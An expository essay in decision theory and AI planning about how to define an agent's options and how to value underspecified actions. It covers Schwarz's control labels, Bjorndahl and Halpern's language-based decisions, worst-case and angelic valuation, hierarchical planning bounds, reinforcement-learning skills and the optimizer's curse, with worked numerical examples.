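Hedden's argument is stronger when someone is still making up her mind. If Pollock can run for Congress only by deciding to, he will face both his wife's anger and her later excitement, so both should count.

Pollock also points out that people often decide to do things and never do them. He might decide to go to the grocery store and then be too distracted to go, without changing his mind. This possibility lowers the value of deciding to go, but he thinks it has no bearing on whether he should go. The professor's case suggests otherwise, since the chance that she would never write the review was a good reason to decline. It also isn't clear that people can always make such decisions. A colleague asked Pollock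 whether an addicted smoker can really decide to stop, or can only say that she has decided.

His objection to tryings is that you can't even try to paint the block if you believe it has burned, whether or not it has. If someone fooled you by only pretending to burn it, you still can't try to paint it. If the block has burned but you think it is sitting in front of some paint sprayers, you can try to paint it by throwing their switch.

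Even though the obstacle is a belief, an agent may not know what she can try. The relevant belief is the one she holds when she comes to act, and by then she may have forgotten which block it was or found that she has no paint. A present decision therefore can't guarantee even an attempt.

### Two kinds of certainty

According to Koon, Hedden later withdrew the requirement that an agent must believe she can do whatever is an option for her. Koon illustrates the difficulty with a woman who believes, but isn't certain, that she can walk a tightrope across a canyon. If "walk across" is one of her options, its value leaves out the possibility of falling, and she might count as irrational for sensibly staying where she is. Belief is too weak a condition, so Schwarz considers two stronger ones:

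- *Modal Certainty*: a proposition is an option only if the agent is certain that she can make it true.
- *Deliberational Certainty*: a proposition is an option only if the agent could rationally become certain of it just by making a decision.

Modal Certainty and Deliberational Certainty both rule out "eat a blueberry" for the walker at the shrub. To separate the two conditions, Schwarz puts two berries in front of her. She knows that one is a blueberry and the other a tutsan, but not which is which. With the earlier values, eating either the left or the right one is worth -45, walking on is worth 0, and "eat the blueberry" is worth 10. Modal Certainty allows "eat the blueberry" as an option because she is certain that she can do it: she can eat either berry, and one of them is the blueberry. Deliberational Certainty correctly excludes it, because no decision could make her certain that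 she was eating the blueberry.

Schwarz makes the same point in a later draft paper, *The Mystery of Agency*, with an example from Frank Jackson. A physician can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with drug A, which relieves the symptoms. Of drugs B and C, one would cure the patient and the other would kill him, but she doesn't know which is which. The option "cure the patient" would have the best outcome, and she knows she can do it, but she doesn't know how, so she should give drug A.

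Even "give drug A" may be too specific. Schwarz supposes that, given the physician's evidence, there is a 0.01% chance that someone has swapped drugs A and C. If C is certainly the lethal drug, relief is worth 5 and killing the patient is worth -10,000, then "give drug A" scores 5, while "give the drug in the packet marked A" scores about 4. A physician who considers only the first description leaves out the chance of killing the patient.

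Deliberational Certainty also rules out the description "eat if and only if these are blueberries", which Schwarz's earlier control constraint seemed to allow. Whether the walker decides to eat or not to eat, she is still only 50% sure that this proposition is true. She can't become certain of it by deciding, so it isn't an option.

The condition has some independent support. Anscombe held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it. In the philosopher Brian Skyrms's models of deliberation, an agent who settles on an option becomes certain of it. Schwarz notes that standard AI models likewise update the agent's probabilities on the action it chooses.

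But almost nothing passes this test. Even after the physician decides to open the packet, she could have a seizure before she reaches it. Describing her option as a decision doesn't help much, because she might be unsure whether she has the willpower to make it, or what exactly she has decided. Schwarz asks whether it would be rational to bet one's life on any such proposition. Both conditions require the agent to be certain of facts that her evidence doesn't settle, which he calls the *evidence problem*.

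### The marksman

Certainty is even harder to find when an agent has many options. Jeffrey described an experienced marksman aiming at a distant target. As he adjusts his posture to conditions such as the wind and the quality of his rifle, he in effect chooses among thousands of combinations of forces in his joints.

An agent shooting at a target can combine the forces in his joints in thousands of ways, and representing his choice requires a separate proposition for each combination. "Shoot at the target" fits too many of these combinations. "Set my joints to exactly these forces" picks out just one, but he doesn't know which forces he is using, so no decision could make him certain of it. A description limited to what the agent knows may therefore be too vague to distinguish one available act from another. Schwarz calls this the *cover problem*.

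Schwarz argues that the marksman has voluntary control over his rifle's direction, even though he doesn't think about it in terms of angles. He points the rifle in one direction and not the opposite one because of what he wants and what he knows about the wind. Schwarz is therefore unconvinced by the reply that the marksman chooses only to aim at the target, and that unconscious processes determine the direction.

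Treating his options as decisions to adopt particular postures doesn't help. Suppose someone offers him a prize for deciding on one exact combination of forces. If that decision were among his options, he would be irrational not to win the prize. But he doesn't know how to win it, and Schwarz points out that rationality doesn't require him to know the forces in his own joints.

*Options as mentalia*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, defends a very different account, in which options are mental representations of courses of behaviour that a person considers feasible for herself. Someone choosing a restaurant chooses only from those she has heard of. A young person who can imagine becoming a doctor still doesn't have it as an option if she doesn't think it's feasible for someone like her.

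This is meant as an account of how people come to have short lists, not as a theory of what they ought to choose. The marksman has finer control than any such list would show. People can also think an action is feasible when it isn't, so "eat a blueberry" could easily be on the walker's mental list.

Schwarz adds an *ability problem*, which is that what an agent can do depends on facts outside her mind that she may not know. Koon turned this conflict into an argument. Schwarz thinks that treating options as decisions is nearly right, but that ordinary descriptions of decisions leave all three problems unsolved.

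### Jeffrey's gambles

Jeffrey noticed that theories of learning have a similar problem. On the traditional account, a person who learns something becomes certain of a proposition. But someone who glances at a cloudy sky doesn't become certain that it is cloudy, and "it looks cloudy" doesn't capture the details that affect her view of the weather. Jeffrey proposed that experience can change her probabilities for several propositions without making any of them certain. Philosophers now call this *Jeffrey conditionalisation*.

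He made a parallel proposal about choice, which few people remember. He proposed that an option is an assignment of probabilities to the things the agent might end up doing. When the walker reaches for a berry, her option might be just under a 50% chance each of eating a blueberry and eating a tutsan, since she could be paralysed or struck by lightning first. Her choice is then a kind of gamble, and describing it this way requires no assumptions about the shrub.

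Schwarz thinks there is something deeply right about this, but he asks where the probabilities come from. For example, a robot may be able to send its motors a command that normally moves it left, but it might fail to move because the floor is slippery or a glass wall is in the way. Its option might be to move left with probability 0.8 and stay put with probability 0.2. If it learns that the floor is probably slippery, its option might change to moving left or staying put with probability 0.5 each.

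A programmer could give the robot a formula for this. Suppose the command always works on a dry floor with no wall, works half the time on a slippery floor with no wall, and never works if there is a wall. The probability of moving left is then

$$Cr(\text{no wall, dry}) + 0.5 \times Cr(\text{no wall, slippery}).$$

If the robot is sure that there is no wall and has credence 0.4 that the floor is slippery, the formula gives 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. If it is certain that the floor is slippery, the result is 0.5. But the 0.5 in the formula is fixed, so the robot can't correct it if its wheels wear smooth or someone fits better tyres. Schwarz wants the robot to work out for itself when the command is likely to succeed, and Jeffrey's account doesn't explain how it could.

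### Control labels

Schwarz's solution is to give each command its own name in the robot's system of probabilities. If *L* is the electrical signal that normally moves the robot left, *L\** is its label. The label is a bare name. It doesn't mean "move left" or even "send this signal", and it entails nothing about the floor, the wall or the robot's movements. The robot's options are its *control labels*, and it evaluates each one by what it expects to happen if it chooses that label.

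Suppose moving left is worth 10 to the robot, spinning its wheels in place -5, and waiting 4. With a 0.8 chance of moving, *L\** is worth

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-5) = 7,$$

so the robot should send the command. With a 0.5 chance, it is worth

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-5) = 2.5,$$

so the robot should wait. "Move left" would have scored 10 both times.

The robot can learn these probabilities from experience. When it chooses *L\**, it becomes certain that it has chosen *L\**, and it can soon observe whether it has moved. Over many attempts, it can learn how often the command works on dry and on wet floors, and it can revise its estimates if its wheels wear down. Schwarz suggests that a newly built robot might start by choosing labels at random to see what they do.

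Labels also give the right answers in the earlier examples. The walker has a label for the command that normally makes her pick and eat a berry. This label doesn't entail that the berry is a blueberry, so it is worth -45. With two berries, the labels for reaching left and reaching right are also worth -45 each. The person who feared paralysis has one label for the command that normally raises her arms and another for the command that normally leaves them down. Both labels are compatible with paralysis, so both are worth -1, and she no longer has any reason to raise her arms.

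The labels carry no information about the world, so an agent can be certain of having chosen one without being certain of any outside fact. This solves the evidence problem. The marksman can have a label for each of his postures, even though he couldn't put any of the postures into words, which solves the cover problem. And because no label entails another, the maximality rule deletes none of them.

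Labels also help with a gap in Savage's theory. The theory treats an option as a function from states to outcomes, but many of these functions correspond to nothing an agent can do. Schwarz suggests, with some idealisation, that the available functions are the ones that come from labels. For example, the walker is sure that her command to eat would bring her a pleasant snack if the shrub is a blueberry and poisoning if it is a tutsan, so the function with those outcomes is available. The function that gives her a pleasant snack in both cases is not available, because no command would bring that about.

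The robot in this story is close to the ones that AI researchers already design. A standard planning model includes a *transition model*, which gives the probability of each new state *s′* after the agent takes action *a* in state *s*:

$$P(s' \mid s, a).$$

Here *a* is only a symbol, and the probabilities contain everything the agent believes about the action's effects. For the robot, the chance of moving left after *L* might be 1 on a dry floor and 0.5 on a slippery one. If the robot has credence 0.4 that the floor is slippery, the overall chance is again 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. This is the programmer's formula, except that the robot can now learn the probabilities 1 and 0.5. Schwarz notes that computer scientists rarely distinguish the command from its label. A programmer can name the symbol "move left" without harm, as long as the agent doesn't assume that choosing it always has that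 effect.

Labels are less useful for giving advice, since "choose *L\**" would mean nothing to a person. Schwarz proposes to treat phrases such as "try to lift your arm" as shorthand for choosing whichever label the agent expects will make the arm rise. On this view, trying is not a special inner act before the movement, so we don't have to say what such an act would be.

### Blocked commands and layers of control

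Labels don't solve the problem of Frankfurt's demon. Suppose you have good reason to turn left, but a demon will strike you down if you are about to decide to turn left. You can't choose the label for turning left, so by the ability requirement that label isn't an option. Yet if you are rational, we should expect you to start choosing it and be struck down, not to turn right. Schwarz excludes such cases by limiting decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions.

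He is more worried by the case where an agent only suspects that there is a demon. The suspicion seems a good reason not to decide to turn left. But the demon would prevent that decision, so conditional on the agent's deciding to turn left, the probability that the demon strikes is zero. The calculation therefore leaves out the danger, just as the description "eat a blueberry" left out the poison.

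Mullen has a proposal for this case. Brenda wants to ford a creek but thinks that a demon may strike her down as she is about to decide to. Instead of "decide to ford the creek", he gives her the option "if I were able to decide to ford the creek, I would". This can be true even if the demon is there, so the danger stays in the calculation. Suppose fording is worth 10, the demon's blow -50, and the chance of a demon is 0.5. "Decide to ford the creek" scores 10. If the longer proposition is no evidence about the demon, it scores

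$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-50) = -20,$$

and Brenda should stay on the bank. The price is that her option is no longer anything like an action, as Mullen acknowledges, and it is hard to say what choosing it would involve.

Schwarz later argues that a well-designed robot could assume that all its commands are available. If we told it to consider whether it could choose a label, we would have to evaluate "try to choose the label" instead, and a demon might block that too. He also observes that most real failures happen after the choice. If the battery is too low to send the signal, the robot has still chosen *L\**, and the failure is a possible outcome of that choice. So designers can deal with most blocked commands by attaching the label to the choice and treating everything after it as an outcome.

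The model also assumes that beliefs and desires lead to action at only one point. People seem to have several layers of control. Schwarz gives the example of choosing between pizza and pasta in a restaurant. A person who decides on pasta still has to choose her words, and her brain has to select the movements of her tongue and lips. She can usually leave these choices to the lower layers, because they don't affect whether she should have pizza or pasta. But if the pasta's name were hard to pronounce and she was afraid of embarrassing herself, she would have to think about how to order it before deciding what to eat.

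## Valuing an action whose details are still open

The details that a description leaves open often matter, though the diner can usually ignore how her tongue and lips will move when she orders. Suppose a traveller is deciding whether to go to the airport. Taking a taxi would be worth 8 to her, taking a bus 5, hitchhiking -20 and staying at home 5. She thinks that if she sets out, she will take a taxi with probability 0.6, take a bus with probability 0.3 and hitchhike with probability 0.1.

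"Travel to the airport" is an *underspecified description*, since she can carry it out in several ways that differ in value. Each more specific way of doing it is a *refinement*. To compare the description with staying at home, she has to give it a single number, and there are four obvious candidates:

| Value "travel to the airport" by... | Value | Staying is worth 5, so |
|---|---|---|
| the average over its refinements | 4.3 | stay |
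| the refinement that would in fact come about | 8, 5 or -20 (4.3 on average, if she doesn't know which) | stay |
| the worst refinement | -20 | stay |
| the best refinement | 8 | go |

The average is 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × (-20) = 4.3. Only the best-case rule recommends going.

Which value she should use depends on where the probabilities come from. If taxis and buses are always waiting outside, but she knows she sometimes hitchhikes on a whim, she can decide to take a taxi, and the right value is 8. Now suppose there are no taxis on four days in ten, and no buses either on one of those four. She can't make a taxi available by deciding to take one, so if she is determined to get to the airport, the right value is 4.3.

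### The average and what would come about

The first two rules give the same number here but can give different numbers in other cases. The average uses the traveller's credence in each refinement given that she goes. This is the evidential formula for "*A* or *B*" with a third possibility added. For each way the world might be, the second rule uses the refinement that would come about if she went.

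Suppose that she tends to set out on days when taxis are plentiful, for reasons she doesn't know. Given that she goes, her credences might be 0.8 for a taxi, 0.2 for a bus and 0 for hitchhiking. The average rises to 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4, which is higher than the value of staying at home. But her going doesn't make taxis more plentiful, so the second rule still gives 4.3. The careless sailor's case raised the same problem, and anyone who preferred the causal formula there should use the second rule here.

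The dispute about Professor Procrastinate also fits this pattern. "Accept the request" leaves open whether she writes the review. Actualists value accepting by what would happen if she accepted, while possibilists in effect value it by its best refinement, which is accepting and then writing the review.

### Options built from descriptions

In Savage's theory an option is a function from states to outcomes, so someone has to specify the states and outcomes first. Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based Decisions*, start with a language instead. It contains finitely many simple sentences, such as "the minimum wage is $15", and their combinations using "and", "or" and "not". If φ is a sentence, *do(φ)* is the act of making φ true somehow. Acts can also be conditional, as in "if the economy is healthy, raise the minimum wage to $15, and otherwise do nothing".

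The description *do(φ)* specifies only that φ will be true. For example, raising the minimum wage might close some businesses or lead others to automate, and two policy-makers can disagree about these effects. Bjorndahl and Halpern therefore add a *selection function*, which takes the current state and a description and returns one state in which the description is true. They think of it as the closest such state. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who used it to interpret sentences such as "if she had gone to the airport, she would have taken a taxi".

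Write *c(s, φ)* for the state that the function picks when the current state is *s*. The expected utility of making φ true is then

$$EU(do(\varphi)) = \sum_{s} Cr(s)\,U(c(s,\varphi)).$$

If there are taxis outside, the closest state in which the traveller reaches the airport is one in which she takes a taxi. If there are only buses, she takes a bus in the closest such state, and if there are neither, she hitchhikes. Each state determines the refinement, so she is uncertain only about which state she is in. Averaging over the states gives 4.3.

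The function can pick a different refinement in each state, so it can also give an either-or option a higher value than any of its parts, as happened with "press *A* or *B*".

### What the representation theorem shows

A *representation theorem* shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. Savage's theorem recovers a person's credences and utilities from her preferences. Bjorndahl and Halpern's theorem also recovers the states and the selection function. The only input is a complete ranking of acts, which has to meet four conditions:

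- *Cancellation*: take two equally long lists of acts, and suppose that in every situation the two lists call for the same things, the same number of times. If each act on the first list except the last is at least as good as its counterpart on the second, then the last act on the second list is at least as good as the last on the first.
- *Centering*: making something true only when it is already true is as good as doing nothing.
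- *Sufficiently specific conditions*: given a complete description of the current situation, the agent treats a vague act as equivalent to one of its more precise versions.
- *Transitivity*: if she treats "*X* or *Y*" as *X*, and "*Y* or *Z*" as *Y*, then she treats "*X* or *Z*" as *X*. Here *X*, *Y* and *Z* are complete descriptions, and the situation is the same throughout.

To illustrate cancellation, suppose the traveller would rather take a taxi in the rain and a bus otherwise than take a taxi whatever the weather. The two plans differ only on dry days, so she must prefer the bus on dry days. She should therefore also prefer taking a bus whatever the weather to taking a bus in the rain and a taxi otherwise. Cancellation requires this because the first and last of these four plans together call for one taxi and one bus in every kind of weather, and so do the middle two.

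The condition about specific situations is mainly what fixes the details. Suppose the traveller knows everything about the situation that her language can express, and still thinks she would be equally likely to take a taxi or a bus. "Take a taxi or a bus" is then worth 6.5 to her. The condition requires it to be worth either 8, the value of the taxi, or 5, the value of the bus, so she violates it. She could satisfy it only if her language could also express whatever would determine which of the two she took.

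The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the selection function matches what would really happen, because the function comes from the agent's preferences. An optimist who always treats "travel to the airport" as "take a taxi" can meet all four conditions. The theorem would represent her as always treating a taxi as the closest possibility, and she would set out expecting 8 even if there were no taxis in the city. Bjorndahl and Halpern point out that two people with the same probabilities and utilities could choose differently because they fill in the details differently. Their preferences don't show whether either of them has filled in the details correctly.

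The proof also requires the agent to rank a great many acts. These must include making each complete description true and, for each pair of complete descriptions, making one or the other true. With ten simple sentences, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete descriptions and 523,776 pairs. Bjorndahl and Halpern leave open whether ranking fewer acts would be enough.

### Sequences and wording

Plans usually have several steps. Bjorndahl and Halpern (2023), in *Sequential Language-based Decisions*, add acts of the form "do α, then do β". In their framework, an act takes the agent from one state to another of the same kind, so the second act starts in whatever state the first one leaves her in. How the first step goes can therefore affect the second. For example, if the traveller plans to travel to the airport and then buy a ticket with cash, she may be unable to buy it if she spent the cash on a taxi.

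This makes the theorem much harder to prove. A complete description of the present no longer determines what a plan will do, because a later step may depend on a detail that an earlier step left open. The states in the proof therefore contain a tree of possibilities, ranked at each branch by how close they are to that point. The theorem for sequences uses only a version of cancellation, which Bjorndahl and Halpern admit is "not particularly intuitive" and hope to break down into simpler conditions.

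Cancellation implies that the agent must be indifferent between acts whose descriptions are logically equivalent. But people also react to wording when the outcomes are the same, and *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews experiments that show this. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues found that people refused more often when refusing was called "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it was called "reducing the proposer's payoff", although the payments were identical. In another game, people were more likely to choose the split with the largest total when the experimenters called it "more generous".

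Bjorndahl and Halpern can represent such a person by treating the two labels as different simple sentences, neither of which entails the other. This describes her choices accurately but leaves open whether she has a good reason to choose differently under the two labels. If "rejecting an unfair offer" matters to her in itself, the outcomes were never the same; otherwise, the label has changed her decision without changing anything she cares about.

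### When someone else fills in the details

A person negotiating a contract has no reason to think that the open details will be settled in her favour. If a clause is loosely worded, the other party may choose the reading that suits her least. *Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences* (Piermont and Pivato, 2024) uses this and similar examples, such as a bureaucrat who asks how a decision could go wrong and whether he would be blamed.

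They start with an agent who ranks descriptions. There are no probabilities and no ready-made list of outcomes. The agent can join descriptions with "and" and "or", but she doesn't need a "not", since it may make sense to talk about all apples but not about all non-apples. Two axioms govern her ranking:

- If one description is more specific than another, it is at least as good.
- If *a* and *a′* are both strictly better than *b*, then "*a* or *a′*" is also strictly better than *b*.

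Piermont and Pivato prove that a complete and transitive ranking satisfies both axioms exactly when it is a worst-case ranking. This means there is a set of outcomes, ranked from better to worse, such that *a* is at least as good as *b* if and only if, for every outcome that fits *a*, some outcome that fits *b* is no better than it. When there are finitely many outcomes, this means comparing the worst outcome that fits each description.

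A cautious agent satisfies the axioms. Adding detail to a description can only remove possible outcomes, so the worst remaining outcome can't be any worse. And if the worst ways of doing *a* and of doing *a′* are both better than the worst way of doing *b*, then the worst way of doing *a* or *a′* is also better than the worst way of doing *b*.

For the traveller, "take a taxi" is worth 8 on this rule, "take a taxi or a bus" is worth 5, and "travel to the airport" and "hitchhike" are both worth -20. She is therefore indifferent between setting out without having chosen how to travel and deciding to hitchhike, which seems far too pessimistic if nobody is trying to make her hitchhike. By contrast, an agent who takes averages values travelling at 4.3 and hitchhiking at -20. Her values violate the first axiom, since hitchhiking is the more specific description. But they satisfy the second whenever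 *a* and *a′* are mutually exclusive, because the average of two numbers above a threshold is also above it. So the case for worst-case valuation depends mainly on the first axiom.

The worst-case rule also ignores how likely the worst case is. If the chance of hitchhiking fell to one in a thousand, and taxis remained twice as likely as buses, the average would rise to about 7. But the worst case would still be -20, so the traveller would stay at home.

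Even a rule this cautious doesn't protect the walker at the shrub. "Eat a blueberry" is more specific than "eat a berry", so by the first axiom it must be at least as good. Its worst case is 10, compared with -100 for "eat a berry" and 0 for walking on, so a walker who follows the rule will eat the berry if "eat a blueberry" is on her list.

The first axiom makes sense for contracts because the other party has to make the description true. If a grower promises to deliver blueberries, not just berries, he can't deliver tutsans without breaking the contract. But nobody has promised the walker anything about the shrub. Worst-case valuation therefore handles details that someone else will fill in, but an agent who uses it still has to keep presupposed facts out of her descriptions.

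Piermont and Pivato remark that reversing their axioms gives best-case valuation. Under the reversed first axiom, a less specific description is at least as good as a more specific one. Under the reversed second axiom, if *b* is strictly better than both *a* and *a′*, it is strictly better than "*a* or *a′*". They suggest this version for an agent who expects to choose the outcome herself, or to have an ally choose it, and compare it with the economist David Kreps's work on people who value flexibility. For such a person, an open description is like a menu, where an extra dish does no harm because she can ignore it.

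### High-level actions in planning

AI planning researchers have the same problem, because most useful plans are too long to work out in full detail. Wolfe, in *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning*, gives the example of earning a doctorate, which may take millions of small actions, such as reading a word or striking a key. A planner can't search through all the combinations, so it has to use *high-level actions*, such as writing a paragraph, and break them down into simpler ones later.

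The teaching notebook *planning hierarchical search.ipynb* works through a trip much like the traveller's. She is at home with a car and some cash, and she wants to get to San Francisco airport without spending the cash. The high-level action of going from home to the airport has two refinements. She can drive to the long-term car park and take a shuttle, or she can take a taxi, which uses up her cash. The program checks the car and shuttle plan first and returns it because it meets the goal, so it never tries the taxi.

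The notebook lists only two effects for the high-level action itself: she is at the airport and no longer at home. Planning programs usually assume that an action changes nothing beyond its listed effects, so the list implies that she keeps her cash, which is false if she takes the taxi. This causes no trouble in the notebook because the program checks the goal only after replacing every high-level action with simple ones. But checking so late gives up much of the advantage of using high-level actions, because a plan with twenty of them, each with two refinements, has more than a million complete versions.

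Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe wanted planners to be able to check whether a high-level plan works before filling in the details. They proposed an *angelic semantics*, which defines the meaning of a high-level action as the set of all states the agent could reach by some refinement of it. For example, an agent going from home to the airport could drive and arrive with her cash and her car in the car park, or take a taxi and arrive with no cash and her car at home. The set contains both states. The plan works if at least one state in the set satisfies the goal, because the agent can choose a refinement that leads to that state.

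This is best-case valuation, applied first to whether a plan succeeds and then to its cost. The opposite assumption, which computer scientists call "demonic", is that an adversary chooses the refinement. A plan then works only if every state in the set satisfies the goal, so the trip to the airport would fail because it might leave her without cash.

### Optimistic and pessimistic bounds

The set of reachable states can be very large. A robot that picks up a cup could end up with its arm in any of thousands of positions. Planners therefore use two approximations. An *optimistic* description includes every state the agent can reach, and possibly some it can't, and never overestimates the cost of reaching a state. A *pessimistic* description includes only states the agent can reach, though possibly not all of them, and never underestimates that cost.

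The planner can use them as follows:

| Does the description include a goal state? | What the planner does |
|---|---|
| Optimistic: no | discards the plan, because no refinement can work |
| Pessimistic: yes | commits to the plan, because some refinement is certain to work |
| Optimistic: yes, pessimistic: no | replaces a high-level action with its refinements and checks again |

A similar method works when the planner is minimizing a quantity such as travel time. Suppose the traveller only wants to get to the airport quickly. With the best choice of refinement, going by road takes between 30 and 50 minutes, and going by rail takes between 60 and 90. The planner can discard every rail plan without checking a timetable, because the best road plan takes at most 50 minutes and every rail plan takes at least 60.

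If the lower bound for rail were 40 minutes, the ranges would overlap, and the planner would have to describe the options in more detail. It might split "go by road" into a taxi, which takes between 30 and 35 minutes, and a bus, which takes between 45 and 50. The taxi's upper bound of 35 is below the lower bounds for both the bus and the railway, so the planner can discard them both without working out exactly how long the taxi will take.

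In *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning*, Vega-Brown and Roy (2018) ask when this kind of pruning is safe. For each high-level plan and each pair of starting and finishing states, they consider the lowest cost of any detailed path that fits the plan. One plan *dominates* another if this cost is lower for every pair of states that the other can connect. The condition covers every pair because a quick route to the wrong terminal can't replace a slower route to the right one.

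They show that two properties are enough to ensure that the planner never throws away its best path:

- Every detailed path that fits a high-level action also fits one of its listed refinements.
- The true cheapest cost always lies between the lower and upper bounds.

Without the first property, the planner could lose the best path while replacing an action with its refinements. The notebook's traveller, for instance, can't take a bus because her first list of refinements doesn't include one. A planner may therefore find the best plan its hierarchy allows and still miss a better one. Without the second property, the planner might discard a good plan because of a false estimate.

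Vega-Brown and Roy tested their method on problems such as guiding a robot through a building where it must press the right switches to open the doors. They found near-optimal paths in problems with about 10¹³ states.

In Wolfe, Marthi and Russell's *Decomposed Hierarchical Planning*, the gains also depend on the problem. On a simplified task in which a robot moves three objects between tables, their planner DASH-A\*, which uses optimistic bounds and reuses solutions to parts of the problem, took a median of 8 seconds, while a planner without high-level actions took 382. But on a continuous version of the task, where the bounds were loose, DASH-A\* took 29 seconds and a hierarchical planner without bounds took 18. Each median covers only five problems, but the pattern makes sense, since a loose bound takes time to compute and rarely rules anything out.

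Related work in logic gives a stricter test for the high-level description itself. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) describes an agent in both high-level and low-level terms and maps each high-level action to a low-level program. The high-level description is a *sound abstraction* if the agent's possible steps in the two descriptions correspond and lead to corresponding situations. The agent can then plan in high-level terms and be sure that it can carry out the plan in low-level ones. The notebook's list of effects would fail this test because it leaves out the taxi's effect on the traveller's cash.

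### When the best case is the right value

Angelic planning is compatible with the rule that an agent should not assume success, because its optimism is about the agent's own later choices, which the agent can make as planned. Eating a blueberry is different because no later choice by the walker determines the berry's species.

Even when the agent makes the later choice, it also needs to know enough to make it well. Suppose the traveller can drive to the airport through a tunnel or over a bridge. One of them is closed, and she thinks it equally likely to be either. The open route is worth 8 to her and the closed one -20, because she would miss her flight. Whichever is closed, some refinement of "drive to the airport" is worth 8, so its best-case value is 8. But if she has to choose a route without finding out, each one is worth

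$$0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times (-20) = -6,$$

and she should stay at home. If she will hear a traffic report before the road divides, 8 is correct.

The difference is in the order of two operations. Write *r* for a refinement and *s* for a state. An agent who will learn the state before choosing can take the best refinement in each state and then average. An agent who won't learn it has to average each refinement over the states and then take the best. The first number is never lower than the second:

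$$\sum_s Cr(s)\,\max_r U(r,s) \;\ge\; \max_r \sum_s Cr(s)\,U(r,s).$$

In the tunnel example, the two sides are 8 and -6. They would be equal if one refinement were best in every state, because the agent would then have nothing useful to learn. With partial information, such as a report that is sometimes wrong, the right value lies between them.

The robots in these planning problems have a complete map and actions with predictable effects, so the two numbers are the same. Wolfe and colleagues list partly observable and random environments as future work. A planner for such environments can still use the best-case value as an optimistic bound, because no refinement can have a higher value. The planner could safely discard "drive to the airport" if 8 were too low, but a best-case value of 8 would not be enough reason to choose it.

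Valuing an action by its best case also assumes that whoever chooses the refinement wants what the agent wants. If the traveller asks an assistant to get her to the airport, she should use the best case only if he knows the routes and cares whether she catches her flight. If he cares only about saving money, he may have her hitchhike. The same applies to a program that writes a broad instruction and passes it to another program, as some language-model planners do.

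### Skills in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh showed how such an agent could use actions that last many steps. They called these actions "options", but "skills" is less confusing here. A skill has a set of states in which it can start, a stored policy that picks a simple action in each state, and a condition for stopping.

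A skill called "travel to the airport" sounds just like a high-level action, but the stored policy already settles how the agent will carry it out. Its value is the average reward that the agent can expect if it follows *that* policy. Let *k* be the skill, *n* the number of steps before it stops, *r* with a number the reward at that step, and *s′* the state in which it stops. Then

$$Q(s,k) = E\big[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_n + \gamma^n V(s')\big].$$

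Here *E* stands for the average over what might happen, *V(s′)* is the value of carrying on from where the skill stops, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose the traveller's policy is to take a taxi if there is one, otherwise a bus, and otherwise to hitchhike. The skill is worth 4.3, so she should stay at home. Now change the policy so that she goes home again if there is neither a taxi nor a bus, which is worth 4 because she has wasted some time. The skill is then worth

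$$0.6 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 4 = 6.7,$$

and she should set out. Both skills could have the same name, and the best case is 8 for each of them.

Parr's Berkeley dissertation, *Hierarchical Control and Learning for Markov Decision Processes*, shows how to turn a policy for one region of a problem into a single action. A robot might have a policy for getting out of a particular room. Once it has worked out how likely the policy is to bring it to each door, how long that takes and how much reward to expect along the way, it can plan a route through the building without planning its movements inside the room again.

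These numbers are accurate only to the extent that the policy that produced them matches the one the robot will run. If the robot later learns a better way across the room, the old value is too low. If someone puts a table in the way, the old value may be too high. Unlike an angelic planner, the robot can't correct this by planning to choose well inside the room, because the stored policy will make those choices.

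Choosing *between* skills is different, because the robot still makes that choice itself. A plan that leaves open which skill to use next can have the value of the best skill, as long as the robot will know which skill is best when it has to choose.

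## How the number of descriptions changes the choice

A robot choosing among its skills usually has to estimate their values from a limited number of trials, so some estimates will be too high and others too low. If it picks the skill with the highest estimate, it will tend to pick one it has overrated. The same goes for any agent that scores a list of descriptions and takes the top one. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if no individual estimate is biased.

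In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and the estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the decision maker should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The expected disappointment is smaller when the true values differ, because the errors then change which option ranks highest less often. The original figures overstated this reduction, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first published, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

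### A safe option and a growing list of risky ones

Being disappointed does no harm if the agent still picks the best option. But suppose she has a safe option that she knows is worth 1, and some risky ones that are really worth 0. Her estimates of the risky ones have the same independent errors as before. She makes a mistake if any of them comes out above 1. The chance that a single estimate stays below 1 is 0.841, so with *n* risky options the chance of a mistake is

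$$1 - 0.841^n.$$

The chance that she mistakenly chooses a risky option is about 16% when her list has one, 82% when it has ten and nearly 100% when it has a hundred. Each mistake reduces the true value of her choice by 1, so the average value falls from 0.84 to 0.18 and then to almost 0. With no risky options, she would always get 1.

A risky option looks better than the safe one more often when its estimate is noisier. For a single risky option, this would happen 37% of the time if the standard deviation of the error were 3, and almost never if it were 0.25. In a list that mixes options with noisy and precise estimates, the highest estimates therefore tend to belong to the options the agent knows least about.

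More careful estimates would reduce this error, but not the overstatement that occurs when a description presupposes a fact, as "eat a blueberry" does.

### Ten options or ten names for one

So far each risky option has had its own error. Descriptions of the same act, or of similar acts, often share their errors. If an agent overrates a boat's seaworthiness, she will overrate "sail to Jamaica" and "sail to Cuba" together. The chance of a mistake then grows more slowly with the length of the list:

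| Risky options | Errors independent | Half the error variance shared | Errors identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 16% |
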